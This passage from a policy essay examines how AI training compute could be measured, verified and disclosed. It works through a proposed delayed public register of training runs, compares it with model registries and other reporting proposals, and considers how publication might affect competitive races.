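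| Producing training data with an older model | 2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | No |
| An earlier run that failed | 4 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | No |
| An update after release | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.85 × 10^26 | Yes, from the date of the update |

If the law didn't define a run, the developer could defend any total from 8 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, to 1.85 × 10^26, which is nearly twice the threshold. Under the proposed rules, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 at release and 1.25 × 10^26 after the update.

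Erben and colleagues count all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, as well as work that produces training material specific to the model in its current state. They leave out failed runs because those don't change the final model. That makes sense for a measure of what a model can do, but a regulator that wants to know how much computation a company is using would miss 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a fifth of the project's total.

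Training data written by other AI models is a harder case. The study leaves out the computation used to produce it because a developer can reuse the data for other models, but the AI Act's recitals list generating synthetic data among the activities that add to a model's abilities. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. But if a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps only the best one, each token kept takes about 200 operations per parameter to produce, or 33 times as much as training on it.

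Reinforcement learning often involves the same kind of work, but the model in training writes the answers itself, so the study would count that work. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A developer that counted only the learning would leave out more than 99% of the computation. Estimates based on hardware avoid this mistake because they cover everything the chips did.

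Combining finished models can change the total even more. If a developer builds one model out of ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP, it could report the sum, 10^26 FLOP, or only the largest, 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues prefer the largest, though they accept that this could hide some computation and that regulators might have to change the rule.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor work that adds up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.9 × 10^25 for smaller stages might then report only the first figure, despite having used 1.04 × 10^26 in total. A 20% allowance is reasonable for a measurement this imprecise, but it matters a great deal for developers close to the threshold.

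Even the choice of average can determine whether a developer must report a run. The study's method uses two estimates from the developer, one based on hardware and one on the model's design. The main text combines them with a geometric mean, while the annex uses a harmonic mean. If the estimates are 0.8 × 10^26 and 1.26 × 10^26, the geometric mean is just over 10^26 and the harmonic mean is about 0.98 × 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to report the run only under the main text's version.

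The rules would also need to define when a run starts and ends. A run could begin with the first small experiments, two to six weeks before the main training, or with the main training itself. It could end when pre-training ends, when reinforcement learning ends or when the company releases the model. If pre-training ends on June 29 and reinforcement learning on September 15, a six-month delay before publication would expire on either December 29 or March 15. Some developers may also move toward updating a model continuously, which would leave no natural end date. Share trades don't have this problem because the reporting clock starts when both sides have agreed on the terms.

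### Checking a declared figure

The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to compare the developer's two estimates. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that something was wrong. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a regulator couldn't infer much from a small difference.

The developer supplies both numbers, so this check, like FINRA's comparison of dark pools' totals with their trade reports, is better at catching mistakes than lies. The regulator could ask for the figures behind each estimate, such as chip logs and the number of training tokens, and make a third estimate from electricity use. A false account would then have to be consistent across more data. Detailed logs are awkward to handle because some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes, so the study suggests that regulators accept cluster-wide averages.

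A cloud company's records would be better evidence than the developer's own because they come from a separate party. The cloud company most closely resembles the second broker in a share trade, whose books can be checked against the first broker's report. Its records would usually show only the maximum computation a customer could have used, so they could expose an impossibly large claim more easily than a modest understatement. Getting more precise figures would require measuring what the chips were doing.

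When a developer owns its data center, or belongs to the same business as its cloud company, there are no independent records to check its report against. European regulators also have limited reach, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Under a voluntary system, a developer could ask its cloud company to confirm the reported figure. That might help honest developers prove that their reports are right, but a dishonest one wouldn't ask.

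### Looking for runs that nobody declared

To find an undeclared run, a regulator first needs to know who could have carried one out. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks identify theirs to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, required disclosures and reports of large chip sales. Satellite images and energy data could help find clusters missing from the map, though Erben and colleagues would use such monitoring only as a last resort, for companies already under serious suspicion.

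These methods are fairly practical because few companies own enough chips for a run above the threshold. But the methods only identify companies that could do such a run, and a company with a large cluster may have an ordinary use for it.

A regulator could also estimate a run's size from the model's test results, but the estimate can be badly wrong. Larger runs have tended to produce better models, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute might have used more than its developer admitted. But Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of about $500,000. A regulator that judged Magic's run by the quality of the model would have overestimated its size by a factor of about 50 and suspected an honest company of lying. To clear its name,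 the company might have to show the regulator the methods that made it efficient.

Chips that securely recorded their own work would give regulators much stronger evidence, but the technology for a complete system did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote. Ordinary chips report their power use, temperature and activity, which reveal nothing about the model's data or parameters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a program could recognize training from these readings. It was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of Nvidia chip, but its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not seen before.

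False alarms would also be a nuisance. The program mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a cloud company would get about 30 false alarms for every 1,000 jobs that weren't training. The experiments were also small, using at most eight chips at a time and about 117 chip-hours in total. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would use that many chip-hours in 26 seconds. A very large run might be easier to detect because it lasts for months, but the researchers didn't test one.

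The results also assume that the owner of the chips can't falsify the readings, and preventing that would take extra security in the hardware. Even after recognizing that chips were used for training, the regulator would have to work out which ones belonged to the same run and add up their hours before it could compare the total with the developer's report.

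## A worked design for a delayed public record of training runs

Trading rules and AI laws already contain most of the parts of a delayed public record, but nobody appears to have combined them. The scheme below is an illustration of how they could fit together. No government or policy group has proposed it, and a legislature could choose different dates and cutoffs.

The scheme covers every training run above 10^26 FLOP, including runs that fail, and produces three records of each one.

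| Record | When | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential file | One business day after the run passes 10^26 FLOP, and again when it ends | Developer, planned and actual FLOP, dates, site, hardware, outcome | Regulator |
| Quarterly count | About six weeks after the quarter | Number of runs that ended, by size band | Everyone |
| Named entry | Twelve months after the run ends, or at release if sooner | Developer, size band, quarters of start and finish | Everyone |

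The count roughly corresponds to the tape, and the named entry corresponds to FINRA's weekly totals. The confidential file starts earlier than a trade report does, because a regulator that waited for a training run to end might learn of the run months late.

The size bands run from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, from 10^27 to 10^28, and above 10^28. They are wide because an exact figure can help competitors reconstruct a developer's methods. One developer gave Wan and colleagues this reason for withholding its FLOP count, saying that competitors could combine the number with the model's parameters and design.

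A few further rules keep readers from inferring too much from the public records. An entry published exactly a year after a run ended would reveal the finish date, so the regulator publishes these entries in batches at the start of each quarter, which makes the wait between 12 and 15 months. If fewer than three developers finished a run in a quarter, the regulator withholds the count and adds it to the next quarter's. This includes counts of zero, because if zeros were published, readers could infer from a missing count that one or two developers had finished a run.

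A run ends when the developer puts the model to use, abandons it or leaves its parameters unchanged for 30 days. If a developer updates a model continuously, the run counts as finished after a year and a new one begins. The law has to state from the beginning that names and bands will become public. Otherwise, under the *Monsanto* ruling, the government might have to compensate developers when it publishes them.

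*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends a similar delay for research materials. At one of its four levels of disclosure, researchers immediately state publicly that they are withholding material and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

### Three runs through the scheme

Suppose three developers each finish a run between April and June 2027. Only the 2 × 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example leads to a release.

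| | Released | Kept internal | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | March 1 | January 11 | April 5 |
| Passes 10^26 FLOP | April 30 | February 1 | May 19 |
| Ends | June 29 | May 20 | June 10 |
| Final size | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Afterward | On sale from December 1 | Staff use it from June | The developer abandons it |

The next table shows who knows what about them over the following year and a half.

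| Date | Public | Competitors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2027 | Nothing | Whatever they hear from suppliers and new hires | Who is training the internal model, where, and the planned size |
| June 30, 2027 | Nothing | The same kind of hints about all three runs | The exact size of each run, and that one failed |
| Mid-August 2027 | Three runs of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP ended between April and June | The same count, from which each of the three developers can subtract its own run | Whether the suppliers' figures match the developers' |
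| December 1, 2027 | Who trained the released model, its size band and its quarters | The same, and that two runs from that quarter remain unreleased | Nothing new |
| July 1, 2028 | Who carried out the other two runs, with their bands and quarters | The same, with better guesses about which run failed | Nothing new |

Under current American law, the public would get a report on the released model on December 1, without the model's size, and nothing about the other two runs. The scheme therefore adds the most information when a developer never releases the model.

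In July 2028, though, the public can't tell the internal model from the failed one. Both entries name a developer and show the same size band and a finish between April and June 2027. This spares one company some embarrassment, but it hides which company has been using a powerful model that outsiders can't test. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that developers publish high-level summaries of how they govern such models and give sensitive details to regulators. The named entry could follow the same approach by adding the word "released", "internal" or "unused". Disclosing a year-old failure is mildly embarrassing but doesn't show a competitor how to do anything.

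### What a year's delay protects

By the decay formula given earlier, a secret keeps about 6% of its value after a year if its half-life is three months, and 25% if its half-life is six months. Because of the quarterly batches, the internal run is published after a little over 13 months, when these figures have fallen to about 5% and 21%.

When the count comes out in mid-August 2027, it is too early to publish a name, because that run is less than three months old and its secret still has 50% to 70% of its value.

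Nobody has measured the half-life of this kind of secret. It is probably shorter when models are improving quickly, as OpenAI's loss record suggests they have been since early 2026. If the half-life were six months, reaching 6% would take two years. The public would wait twice as long, and by then the fact might interest mainly historians.

The regulator might also want to publish the total computation used each quarter, which in this example is 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer of the released model can subtract its own 2 × 10^26, which leaves 7.5 × 10^26 for the other two. That overestimates the largest run by 25%, so the total would pass the p-percent rule with p set at 10 or even 20.

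But everyone knows that a reportable run is at least 10^26 FLOP, so the same developer can subtract that minimum too and conclude that the largest run was at most 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, only 8% above the real figure. The rule must be adjusted for any figure with a known minimum, and the total fails the adjusted rule at p = 10. The scheme therefore publishes no total. From the count alone, the developer learns only that the other two runs were each between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

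### Guessing the names

Critics could fairly object that leaving out names achieves little because so few companies can afford these runs. Suppose outsiders think six companies could have done a run, and that no company did more than one. In August 2027, there are 20 possible sets of three companies that could have done the three runs. After the December 1 release, five companies remain as candidates for two runs, so there are 10 possible pairs. If two of the five were clearly short of chips that spring, only three pairs are left.

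The company whose run failed can infer even more. It subtracts its own run and the released one, and learns that exactly one other developer has an unreleased model from that quarter. The regulator could make this inference harder by leaving the quarters off the entry at release and adding them a year after the run ended, but the public would learn less at first.

Outsiders already estimate how much compute was used to train released models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. When a developer doesn't publish the details, Epoch bases its estimate on how well the model does in tests. For a released model, the named entry would mostly confirm or correct such an estimate.

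More reporters would help. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But that threshold is a tenth of the scheme's, and a hundred models from five companies would do little to hide which company trained each one. It seems safer to assume that competitors will guess the names. The count would probably still be tolerable, since a correct guess reveals only that a company known to be training large models has finished another one, of uncertain size.

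### The supplier's matching report

A developer could leave a run out or understate it, so the scheme requires a second report from whoever supplied the computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier recommendation by Heim and others that cloud companies report how much computation each developer uses.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how a cloud company could calculate it. The company collects its records of which customer used which chips and applies to each job the same hardware formula that outsiders use to estimate a run. It then adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed. In the paper, cloud companies report twice a year, but the scheme would need the figures every quarter, before the count comes out.

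Suppose the failed run used 65,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 66 days. At full speed they would have done 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the usual utilization of 20% to 60%, they did between 0.7 and 2.2 × 10^26. The bill alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether the run passed the threshold, so the cloud company also has to measure utilization. At 40%, the total is 1.5 × 10^26, as the developer reported.

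Cloud companies' records have two large gaps, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They don't cover chips that a developer owns, and each company sees only its own customers' use. If the developer had split the failed run evenly between two cloud companies, each would have recorded about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and had nothing to report. The scheme therefore requires cloud companies to report every customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, so that the regulator can add up each customer's use across companies. A determined developer could still use a dozen suppliers, though coordinating one training run across all of them would be slow and expensive.

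For developers with their own data centers, the regulator has to rely on chip sellers' records and electricity bills. With these, it would detect an unreported run of this size more easily than a figure lowered from 1.1 × 10^27 to 9.9 × 10^26 to get into a lower band.

### Registries that only the government can read

The best-developed alternatives are registries of models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made an early case for one, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates the proposal. Under it, to deploy a large model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government how much computation and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, how the developer had tested the model and what risks it knew about.

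Hadfield calls the aim "legibility", meaning the state can see what it may later have to regulate. The original proposal set its threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government knew least about whatever came next. It did not claim that danger began at that size. All disclosures would stay confidential, although Hadfield says governments could adopt public transparency rules alongside the registry.

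*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detailed design for a model registry. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, then check or update the entry twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and file a complete new entry only when a model exceeded the largest in its family by, for example, 20%, or after a set number of years. The government could fine a developer a percentage of its yearly revenue for failing to register. The public could look up whether a model was registered but see nothing else about it.

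The released model would appear on this registry by December 1, 2027, but the other two runs never would. McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration during development but decided against it for now, because early figures would be less reliable and developers would have to report many experiments that came to nothing. They accept that a model can cause harm before release and that governments should eventually be able to see into development. The case for waiting has weakened since 2024 because developers now rely on unreleased models for much of their own research.

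They also object to quarterly filing, which they think would put constant administrative pressure on developers without much extra safety information. Under this scheme, events trigger most filings, so a developer with one large run a year would send the regulator two filings about it. The developer would also send a single line in any quarter without a run, because the regulator couldn't otherwise tell whether there was no run or the report was missing.

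The sharpest disagreement is over whether to publish the records. McKernon and colleagues say that disclosing details such as training compute could help competitors or encourage developers to race, and they note that industry would resist a confidential registry less. The dark pool cases partly support them, because examiners with access to private records did more to expose misconduct than the public tape did.

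*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the opposing case that journalists, researchers and campaigners can help hold companies to account only if they can see the information, though it warns that transparency alone doesn't fix anything. With a confidential registry, outsiders also can't tell whether the regulator is paying attention. If a named entry in July 2028 showed that a company had used a very large model internally for a year, a legislator could ask what the regulator had done about it.

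Registries deal with foreign developers better than the scheme does. A government can't easily make a foreign company report its training runs, so those runs could be missing from the count. Hadfield would require business customers to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. A foreign developer that skipped registration would lose those customers. The government could also suspend a dangerous model's registration, and businesses would then have to stop using it.

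The scheme could adopt this check by requiring developers to file a training record before they can register a model. That would cover foreign developers that sell to American businesses, but not a foreign laboratory that uses its model only internally. It might also miss a model that businesses download and run on their own computers, since Hadfield leaves open whether those businesses would have to check its registration. The regulator would have to label the count as covering only reported runs, or readers might mistake it for a worldwide figure.

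### Warnings that can't wait a year

The public entry appears in July 2028, far too late to warn anyone about the internal model. By then, the developer's staff have used the model for 13 months, and if it was going to escape its controls or help someone build a weapon, it may already have done so. The scheme instead warns the regulator through the confidential file, which arrives on February 2, 2027, more than three months before training ends.

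The file is useful only if the regulator can act on it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let senior officials order a developer to halt training, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Government examiners would also test models and inspect safety practices, including for models used only inside the company.

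ARI's blueprint models its reporting timetable on the rules for listed companies, which send the SEC quarterly reports and must announce major events within days. AI developers would file confidentially every quarter, and again within four business days of any material change. The filings would cover how far AI has taken over the developer's own research, which is a better early sign of trouble than the size of a training run. They would include the share of computing power used for work AI systems do on their own, and the share of that work that a human checks.

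The public would get summaries about safety and human oversight, plus a yearly report that combines the developers' figures. ARI doesn't explain how it would keep a total that covers only a handful of companies from revealing their individual figures. It protects developers that correct honest mistakes and promises that no truthful disclosure will by itself lead to a penalty. The scheme should copy both rules, because fear of punishment could lead developers to report less precisely. In the model of confidential requests to the SEC, a manager who expected publication had a similar reason to make the original report less precise.

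ARI's blueprint applies to a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that computation is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. This is a serious objection to a register that lists only large runs, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could be more dangerous than any of the three in the example and would never appear.

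The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating large AI developers rather than particular models. The scheme could adopt part of this by making any company that spends $100 million a year on training report its largest run, whatever that run's size. McKernon and colleagues suggest another remedy, a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

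Neither change would catch a small company that trained a strong general model with as little compute as Magic did. A regulator can use a compute register to find the largest efforts but needs other ways to find the efficient ones.

### Company accounts

Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* proposes relying on ordinary financial reporting. A private American company can generally stay out of the SEC's reporting system as long as it has fewer than 2,000 shareholders, including fewer than 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. A company could therefore be worth $500 billion, have 200 large investors and publish no accounts. Moini would add triggers such as a company's value or revenue, so that large AI developers would have to file the same annual and quarterly reports as listed companies even if they stayed private.

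These reports would cover finances, major contracts, executives' pay and business risks. Moini says this isn't a safety regime. The reports would still help someone checking the named entries, who could question a company that reported billions of dollars in computing costs but no large training runs.

Moini lists Meta's AI division among the companies that worry him, but Meta already files these reports, and a reader can't pick out a single training run in them. A private developer's accounts would probably reveal a little more, since AI is most of what it does, but three runs in a quarter would still be combined in one line for research costs. Moini also says the change needs no new statute. That seems optimistic, because Congress set the current shareholder limits in 2012 and would probably have to add a different kind of trigger.

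The internal run shows the differences between the proposals most clearly.

| Proposal | When the government learns of the internal run | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed public record | February 2, 2027 | An unnamed run in August 2027; the developer's name in July 2028 |
| McKernon and colleagues; Hadfield | Only if the developer decides to deploy the model | Nothing unless the developer registers it |
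| ARI | Probably during 2027, through its examiners | Perhaps a contribution to a yearly total |
| Moini | When the developer publishes its accounts, if it mentions the run | The same |

The scheme would complement ARI's blueprint, which provides for examiners and emergency powers, by adding a public list of runs that neither the developer nor the regulator could keep secret indefinitely.

### A count that could start a race

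Publishing the count might itself do harm. A developer that had planned a careful year could read in August 2027 that three very large runs had just ended, and decide to hurry. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. The experiment was a simplified game, and a company with lawyers and a board may behave differently, but some companies would learn from the count that they had fallen behind.

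*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models countries competing over a dangerous military technology. It finds that countries compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but may take more risks when they discover they are close. The size bands would blur small differences between developers, but a single run in a higher band would show everyone that somebody was well ahead, which might discourage the others or alarm them.

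Secrecy can also drive a race. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies said they supported "pacing", or slowing development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking companies would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, both companies lose everything if a disaster happens, and the risk rises as the leader gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. A company that exceeds the agreed pace has an advantage until its rival notices and starts racing too.

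When the risk is low, both companies race regardless, and when it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even if each hides its progress for a long time. At intermediate risk, pacing works only if the period of hiding is short. Under the model's formula, with a constant risk and the other values from one of its examples, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but becomes the better choice if noticing takes longer than about 0.61 units of time. These units don't correspond to months, so the model can't show whether six weeks is soon enough, though a year is clearly worse.

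The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. Developers get a lot of use from internal models, so the temptation to break away in secret may be stronger than estimated here.

More openness isn't always better, even in theory. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that can stop for good but aren't sure whether their rival would ever do the same. If each moderately trusts the other, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each would like to see the other stop first. With still faster news, stopping becomes safe again. A quarterly count could be fast enough to encourage waiting but too slow to make stopping safe.

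The count would also be a clumsy way to enforce an agreement. With two companies, each could subtract its own runs from the total and know how many the other had done. With six, an unexpected run would show that one company had broken the agreement but not which one, and the five innocent companies might start racing in response.

Companies that had agreed on a limit could instead ask the regulator to check the confidential files and promptly tell all of them whether anyone had exceeded it. If everyone had complied, nobody would need to see anyone else's figures. The companies would have to decide in advance, as part of the agreement, whether the regulator could name a violator. The public count could then come out six months after the quarter instead of six weeks, which would make it less likely to provoke a hurried response.
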